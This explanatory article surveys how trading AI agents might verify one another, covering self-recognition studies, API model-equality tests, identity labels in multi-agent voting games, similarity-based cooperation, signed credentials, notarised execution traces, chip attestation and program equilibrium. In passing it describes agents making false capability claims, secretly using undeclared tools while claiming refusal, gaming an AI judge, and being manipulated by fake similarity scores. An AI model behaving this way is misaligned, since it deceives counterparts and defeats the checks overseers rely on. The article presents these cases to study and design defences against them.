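G. also tested whether that model recognises itself when its instructions give it a different character. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under 22 instructions such as "You are a pirate". It then judged the summaries, either with its normal instructions or in one of the 22 characters.

With its normal instructions, the model labelled 85% to 88% of its ordinary summaries as its own, but almost none of those written by people. The figure was 89% for summaries it had written as a librarian but only 5% for those it had written as a pirate. It also labelled summaries from its base model, the version before assistant training, as its own. The model therefore seems to recognise the usual voice of an AI assistant rather than everything it can write.

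The characters' judgements weren't symmetrical. As a pirate, the model claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. For characters far from the normal assistant, the best predictor of a claim was

H(assistant) − H(character),

with both entropies measured on the same text. If the pirate finds a text much more predictable than the assistant does, it tends to claim the text, even if a dragon wrote it. G. suggests that the model is in effect calculating a likelihood ratio, like the retailer's comparison of two supplier types, with the assistant as the rival author. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from one model.

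Even if the retailer's and supplier's agents both ran on this model, they might not recognise each other if one had instructions to write in an unusual style. An agent running on a different model might be more easily mistaken for the same model if it wrote like an ordinary assistant.

### Comparing many answers at once

An outside tester can avoid relying on a model's opinion by comparing samples of text statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a method in *Model Equality Testing* for customers who want to know whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. The tester needs answers from a trusted copy of the model and does the following:

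1. It sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the company's interface, several times each.
2. It measures how similar the answers to each prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which they match.
3. It adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sources.
4. It shuffles the answers between the sources many times to see how often chance alone produces a result this large.

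Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" half the time and the interface answers "yes" 90% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.5, two answers from the interface agree with probability 0.82, and one answer from each agree with probability 0.5. Adding the first two probabilities and subtracting twice the third gives 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. The result would be zero if the two sources had the same distribution.

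With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes the researchers tried. In the summer of 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial interfaces for four Llama models gave a different distribution of answers than the weights Meta had released. A company may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference doesn't prove fraud.

A dishonest company could notice repeated test prompts and send only those to the real model. Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their test can use ordinary-looking prompts and needs only one answer to each from the interface. It ranks that answer's score among the scores of answers from the trusted copy. If both sources run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so a tenth of the interface's answers should fall in the top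 tenth.

These tests work less well on a supplier's agent than on a public interface, because the supplier's private instructions change the agent's answers. An agent running the advertised model could therefore fail. The retailer would need those instructions to make a fair comparison, which is one reason to want a signed claim of identity as well.

### What happens when agents see each other's labels?

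Agents often learn which model they face from a system prompt, an agent's name or a message header. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied how this information affects groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

In one game, the group had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, it had to vote members out until only a few were left, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. In each round, every agent voted and messaged two others of its choice. The rules did not reward an agent for supporting its own family.

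The researchers ran each game with true family labels, with labels shuffled so that every agent had a false one, and with no labels. They looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt each other's votes, and scored how closely these clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

Without labels, the agents' true families hardly mattered, and scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With true labels, scores rose to 0.24–0.53 in the election and 0.55–0.76 in the removal game. False labels also split the groups, and the clusters followed the labels much more closely than the true families. In one election, a Qwen model that believed it was Gemma described "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front".

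The names themselves weren't necessary. When the researchers replaced them with colours such as teal and coral, the groups split by colour.

The next table gives the share of games in which the group succeeded. In the last two rows, the group also had to answer a difficult science question, and its elected leader's answer counted.

| Game and group size | No labels | False labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
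| Election, 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Election, 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Election, 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Removal, 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| Removal, 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| Removal, 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions, 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| Science questions, 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% |

Labels, whether true or false, lowered the success rate in every row. They also made elections about 40% longer and led agents to generate about 80% more text.

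The rules of the removal game may have encouraged alliances between agents with the same label. The game ended when the number of survivors was no larger than the smallest family, so one whole family could survive together. But the election had no such rule, and groups in it also split by label.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from agents and giving them only information that matters for the task. This makes sense for groups like these, where an agent's family was irrelevant to its task. In other tasks, knowing which model they are dealing with can help agents. When Choi and colleagues had one model explain mathematics problems to another, telling the first model which model it was helping raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%. Knowing which model would judge their answers also helped most models write answers the judge preferred, though this makes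 the judge's verdict less trustworthy.

### Does an agent know its own family?

The retailer could ask the supplier's agent what model it is. Del Giudice and colleagues asked four models which family they belonged to, using the instructions from the election and removal games. They asked each model 20 times in each condition.

The models named their own family in 28 of 80 answers (35%) when they had no label. The researchers counted Gemma's answer, "Gemini", as wrong, although Google makes both. Counting it as correct would raise the figure to at most 60%.

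When given a false label, the models repeated it in 186 of 240 answers (78%) and stated their true family in 26 (11%). The researchers conclude that agents can't reliably detect a false label. However, the instructions had told each model that it was, for example, "a Gpt agent", and a model may repeat this because it follows instructions, even if it could have worked out the truth. Either way, the retailer mostly learns from the agent's answer which label its owner gave it, so an impostor needs only to change a line in its instructions.

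Even a true answer would be weak evidence that the agent keeps its agreements, because its behaviour also depends on its owner's instructions.

### Cooperating because of a similarity score

A score for how similarly two agents make decisions might be more useful than the name of a model family. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models such a score before a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other player got 0.

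In this game, cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives its partner 2, whatever the partner does. Suppose two agents both plan to defect, but if one switches to cooperation, the other will switch too with probability b. Switching then changes an agent's expected payoff by

2b − 1,

so it pays if b is above one-half. If each cooperator instead gave its partner 5 points, b would only have to exceed 20%.

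This reasoning is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice causes, so it should defect no matter how similar the other agent is, because its choice doesn't cause the other's.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The score then affected different models very differently:

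- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating only slightly more often as the score rose.

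The researchers collected only ten answers for each combination of model and score, so small differences in the results mean little. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same information in terms of difference instead of similarity.

More seriously, models often didn't check whether the score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told them the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random numbers much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. An impostor could therefore get some models to cooperate just by showing them a high score.

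Real similarity scores can also mislead models. When models read each other's answers and reasoning, they usually judged the other model to be very similar to themselves, even on a set of expert-level questions where their answers often differed. They averaged 1.62 points in the game when they judged similarity themselves, but only 1.02, barely more than from mutual defection, when they received scores based on how often their answers to those questions agreed.

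The higher average doesn't mean that the models had recognised a trustworthy partner. If GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five models in these games, always defected and the other four always cooperated, the average would be 1.8 points, but GPT-5.4 mini would get 3 points against each of the others and they would get none against it. Agreement about science or morals is weak evidence that a partner will cooperate. To be stronger evidence, the score would have to measure how the partner responds to similarity.

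### When both players are copies

Two copies of the same model seem to have the best chance of predicting each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other players ran the same model. The copies couldn't communicate and played each game only once.

The researchers scored the copies' combined payoff from −1 for the worst possible outcome to +1 for the best. A score of 0 meant they did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy.

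The two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Most of the 11 smaller open-weight models did fairly well when both players benefited from choosing the same action, but several scored below −0.5 in games where they had to choose different actions. Some also did very badly in the battle of the sexes, where players want to match but each prefers a different option, as when the retailer and supplier choose a delivery slot. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in that game.

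A shared habit can explain both the good and the bad results. Suppose each copy chooses action A 90% of the time, independently of the other. They match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18. If they earn a point only for matching, they average 0.82 points, compared with 0.5 if they tossed coins, and score +0.64. If they earn a point only for differing, they average 0.18 and score −0.64.

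Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that when copies of a model need to choose differently, knowing that they are copies hurts them. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they report no comparison with copies that didn't know. Two copies with the same habit would make the same choice either way. To find out whether the knowledge itself hurts, the researchers would have to run the same games without mentioning that the other player is a copy.

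The open-weight models also did worse in teams. When two teams of two or three agents had three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two hosted models out of these games to save money.

If two players use the same strategy and choose between two actions independently, they can't differ more than half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different actions, so its copies must have used something that distinguished them, probably their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. Two trading agents with the same model could use their roles as buyer and seller in the same way. For example, they could settle on the buyer's delivery slot, but only if both copies think of the same rule.

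## What do credentials, execution proofs and disclosed code show about an agent?

Suppose the supplier's agent offers the retailer's agent 1,000 lamps at $80 each, with payment in advance. The retailer has no record of earlier deals to judge by, but it can ask who is responsible for the supplier's agent, which program produced the offer, and what that program will do after the retailer pays.

### Showing a credential

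The supplier's agent begins by sending a credential that contains its public key. Anyone could have copied the credential, so the retailer's agent also sends a challenge:

1. The retailer's agent sends a new random number.
2. The supplier's agent signs that number and both agents' names with its secret key.
3. The retailer's agent checks this signature with the public key in the credential, and checks the issuer's signature on the credential itself.

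The agents then swap roles, so the supplier also learns whom it is dealing with. The exchange proves that whoever answered could use the key at that moment, and that the issuer made the statement in the credential. Whether the statement is true depends on what the issuer checked and what has changed since.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a registry verifies the developer's signing key, a hash of the agent's code and the login of the person who operates the agent before it signs the agent's identity card. The registry also records where the agent runs. The card contains the agent's name, its public key and every permission the agent may ever use. A separate component called the kernel holds the secret key, so the agent's software can request signatures but can't copy the key.

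The hash shows only which code the registry saw. As with a handshake key, the owner can change the agent afterwards. If the agent rents a language model over the internet, the hash of its own code doesn't cover that model.

The supplier's agent can also carry signed statements about its skills and the outside tools it may use. The retailer's agent checks four things about each statement:

- The skill's author or the tool's provider signed it.
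- It names this agent, so another agent can't borrow it.
- The agent's card includes all the permissions that the skill or tool needs.
- It hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked it.

The statement for a stock-checking skill shows at most that the agent holds the skill's code, and nobody has tested whether the agent reports its stock correctly. Zou and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an agent can't advertise abilities it doesn't have.

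Once both agents have passed, their session gets only the permissions that appear on both cards, and the responding agent's own policy can narrow them further. Suppose the retailer's agent may read catalogues, place orders and make payments, while the supplier's may read catalogues, place orders and book couriers. Their session then allows only reading catalogues and placing orders. This stops an agent from using its partner to get around its own limits. But firms trade because they can do different things, and read literally, the rule would stop the retailer's agent from making payments.

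The challenge in the printed protocol is also open to replay, because each agent signs a random number it picked itself, not the one the other agent sent. Someone who recorded the supplier's number and signature could send them to another retailer, which couldn't tell that they were old. Zou and colleagues limit each number to one use within 60 seconds, but the signature doesn't cover the time, and a retailer can recognise a reused number only if it has already seen it. The agents also compute their "shared secret" from values they send each other, so an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection could compute it too.

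Both faults are easy to fix. Each agent could sign the other's number, and the two could agree on a key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper without benchmarks or detailed proofs, and a full specification may well make these changes.

The kernel also signs a record of each action the agent takes. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old record unnoticed. The records could show that the supplier's agent accepted the retailer's payment, but not whether someone had hijacked the agent's software with malicious instructions, because the kernel would sign a hijacked agent's actions too.

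*MAGIQ* focuses more on limiting what a bad agent can do. Owners certify their agents' keys and set a budget of messages for each session. For a budget of three, the agent hashes a secret s₀ three times to get s₃, which its owner signs. It then reveals s₂ with its first message, s₁ with its second and s₀ with its third. The other agent can check each value by hashing it, and after s₀ the first agent has no value left for a fourth message. However, the security model assumes that owners are honest, and a retailer worried about a fraudulent supplier can't assume that.

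### How far have the standards got?

When agents from different firms meet for the first time, a credential is useful only if both firms accept the same issuers and formats. According to *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, there is no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, controller or permissions before an interaction begins. The group plans specifications for agent identifiers, credentials, trust levels, revocation and negotiation between organisations. The finished specifications won't be W3C standards, because community groups work outside W3C's formal standards process.

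The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone further, though mostly on a different problem. In February, it set out its project in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In August, NIST warned that rushed deployments were bringing back outdated security practices, and said identity systems had suffered from the same problems for decades. In September, it finalised guidelines for preventing the misuse of access tokens, the strings that let software into a service (NIST, 2026).

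@IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (roughly, "Human-in-the-loop is no cure-all") summarises the August post, including its warning that people who get too many approval requests start to accept them without reading. So if the supplier's agent reports that a manager approved its offer, the approval is weak evidence that the manager considered it.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's principles in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has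 yet to publish its detailed practice guide.

According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the concept paper, NIST's project isn't aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may cover them. The two trading agents may therefore have to wait longer.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a community group on identity for AI. In its March reply to NIST, the foundation said that what developers have built does not match the detailed results people and agents expect from identity systems (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

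*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. It distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A marketplace could require every trader to use its registry, but no central authority can do that on the open internet, so the retailer has to decide which issuers to believe.

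### Does the agent do what its card declares?

Many agents describe their abilities in an agent card, a format from the open protocol Agent2Agent (A2A). *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by making false claims about its abilities in its card. The agent didn't have to fake its identity.

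Xu and colleagues propose adding a challenge about the agent's current state, such as its workload and whether its abilities are still available. A supplier agent might have an accurate credential for processing large orders but be overloaded today.

There is some evidence that skills, the software behind agents' abilities, are often unsafe. Red Hat, a software company, cites a 2026 audit that found 12% of the skills on the OpenClaw marketplace were malicious. Zou and colleagues cite a finding by Cisco that 26% of the skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities, though a badly written skill can be vulnerable without being malicious. Both figures are second-hand, and the people citing them are promoting their own remedies.

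Red Hat's remedy is AgentTrust, an open-source program that compares an agent's behaviour with its card. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) illustrates it with an agent whose card offers only current weather conditions. AgentTrust generates three kinds of probe:

| Probe | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Within its scope | "What's the weather in Paris?" | Look it up |
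| Outside its scope | A request to schedule a meeting | Refuse |
| Near miss | "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" | Refuse, because this asks about the past |

A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. Red Hat describes three kinds of violation:

- The agent takes on a request it should refuse, for example by checking the weather when someone asks about hiking trails.
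- It politely refuses, but the logs show that it used an undeclared tool before answering.
- It answers a question about today's weather from general knowledge, without looking anything up.

Using a declared tool on a request outside the agent's scope halves the score for that answer. Using an undeclared tool even once sets the agent's whole trust score to zero. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near misses but gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how many bad agents AgentTrust would catch or how many good ones it would fail.

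AgentTrust handles only single exchanges so far. Red Hat acknowledges that the judging model may share the tested agent's weaknesses, and that a hostile agent could learn to write answers the judge scores highly. An agent with dozens of tools is harder to assess because the probes may never require some of its legitimate tools.

The retailer can send probes to the supplier's agent, but it probably can't see the agent's logs, so it would miss an agent that says it refuses a request but uses a forbidden tool anyway. The supplier could share the logs, but it could also edit them first.

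### Proving where an answer came from

The supplier controls the machine its agent runs on, so it could also replace the agent's answers with its own. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases of developers impersonating their own agents for financial gain. The paper's system, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), lets an outsider check that an answer came from the stated agent without trusting the machine's owner.

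Each agent has an identity document that lists the model and its web address, hashes of the code that builds prompts and reads the answers, and the information needed to check proofs. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so the ID changes if the owner switches to another model.

When an agent uses a model over the internet, VET can produce a proof with the help of a notary, a separate server:

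1. The supplier's machine and the notary jointly open an encrypted connection to the model's provider. Neither can complete the session alone.
2. The machine sends a prompt and receives the answer. The notary never sees either in readable form.
3. The notary signs a short value that fixes the contents of the conversation without revealing them.
4. The supplier shows the retailer selected parts of the conversation. The retailer checks them against the notary's signature and the identity document.

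The supplier can hide its API key and private prompts, but the retailer learns less when the supplier hides more. If the retailer sees only the answer "We accept $80", it can't tell whether the supplier told the model to write exactly those words.

Grigor and colleagues timed one short message with and without a notary. They also timed the 32nd message of a conversation. The times are in seconds.

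| Model | Without proof | First message with proof | 32nd message with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

They describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, which is true of the first message. By the 32nd message, however, four of the five models took more than three times as long with a proof as without one, and Mistral 3B took almost eight times as long. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so the notary has more data to process each time. Summarising older messages would help. A few extra seconds hardly matter for an order of 1,000 lamps, but they would matter to an agent that makes many quick trades.

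The proof covers the conversation, not the provider's computation. Tests of commercial interfaces suggest that some providers may secretly substitute a cheaper model. If one does, the notary still signs that model's answer. Cryptographers can also prove that a computation was correct, but doing so takes about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

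The retailer also has to trust the notary, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge conversations. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations.

Even a perfect notary can't stop the supplier from choosing which answers to show. Suppose the agent rejects a doubtful deal 80% of the time. If the supplier runs it ten times, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The supplier can then show the retailer only an acceptance, with a genuine proof. It could also reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't yet show when an agent gave an answer. If the retailer put a new random number in each prompt, the supplier couldn't simply reuse an old proof, but it could still run the agent repeatedly and choose an answer.

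### Asking the chip what is running

If the supplier runs the whole agent on its own computer, a chip can supply the evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside it. Attestation typically works like this:

1. The retailer sends a random number.
2. The chip signs that number and a hash of the program it has loaded, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
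3. The retailer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

Unlike the registry's card, attestation is evidence about the program running now. Grigor and colleagues estimate that it slows a local model by at most about 30%. A supplier that rents its model from a provider would need that provider to offer attestation too, which large providers may not want to do.

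The same kind of chip can relay messages between an agent and an outside service and sign them. In the tests above, this made messages take at most 18% longer. But the relay handles the messages unencrypted, so a flaw in the chip could expose them. Grigor and colleagues therefore built a trading agent that uses a relay for public market prices and a notary for its conversations with the model.

With attestation, the retailer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips, and someone with a working key could sign a false report that a program is running. The risk is greater when the chip is in the supplier's building, because the supplier has a reason to cheat and unlimited physical access to the chip.

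A matching hash also means little unless the retailer knows what the program does. If the retailer can only compare the hash with last month's, a match shows only that the program hasn't changed since then. The program may take instructions that the hash doesn't cover, so to predict the agent's behaviour, the retailer needs to see the code and everything else that can change how it runs.

### What if each agent could read the other's code?

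The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this situation in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that receives the other program's text and then chooses a move. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Two copies of the program cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Ordinary signals fail in the one-round game because an impostor can give the signal and then defect. Here, an impostor that copies the program's text has to run it, so it cooperates.

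However, both programs defect if their texts differ at all, even in a comment, which is a note that doesn't affect what a program does. For example, they defect if the retailer's programmer adds the comment "updated in May" and the supplier's doesn't. Two firms that write their programs separately will practically never produce the same text.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues had programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

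It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955:

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate.
3. This reasoning is itself a proof that if S is provable, then S is true.
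4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
5. A proof of S therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if their comments or programming languages differ. FairBot also cooperates with Always Cooperate. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against Always Defect. It may use slightly stronger assumptions for this proof. The table shows the points each program earns against different opponents.

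| Program | Exact copy | Copy with a changed comment | FairBot | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match program | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

These results assume that the programs can search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limited searches, if the limits are high enough. But a program can be cooperative without anyone being able to find a proof that it is, and FairBot will then defect against it.

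Nobody knows how to prove that an agent built on a large language model will keep its agreements. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which may contain a hidden trigger. Proofs are more realistic for a short program around the model, such as one that decides when to release a payment.

An agent could simulate the other program instead of proving things about it, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If the probability is 5%, two such programs produce a chain of about 20 runs on average before one cooperates outright, and every other program in the chain then cooperates too. Always Defect averages only 1.2 points against this program, so cooperating scores higher.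 This could work with a language model in principle, but the retailer would need a complete copy of the supplier's agent, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised the simulation.

### Why would a firm keep its code secret?

Disclosing code can weaken a firm's bargaining position. If the supplier learns from the code that the retailer's agent would pay up to $95 a lamp, it has no reason to accept $80. Competitors could also copy useful methods, and a dishonest partner could search the code for an input that makes the agent send a payment it shouldn't.

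The firms could disclose only the code that carries out the deal. The retailer's agent could bargain in private, then hand the money to a short public program that pays the supplier when a courier confirms delivery and otherwise returns the money after 30 days. Both firms can read that program, and attestation can show that it is the one running. If the payment rules are also confidential, a program this small is better suited to a cryptographic proof than a language model is.

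With this arrangement, the retailer no longer has to know whether the supplier's agent keeps its agreements, but it has to trust the courier, because the program can't check whether the boxes contain lamps.
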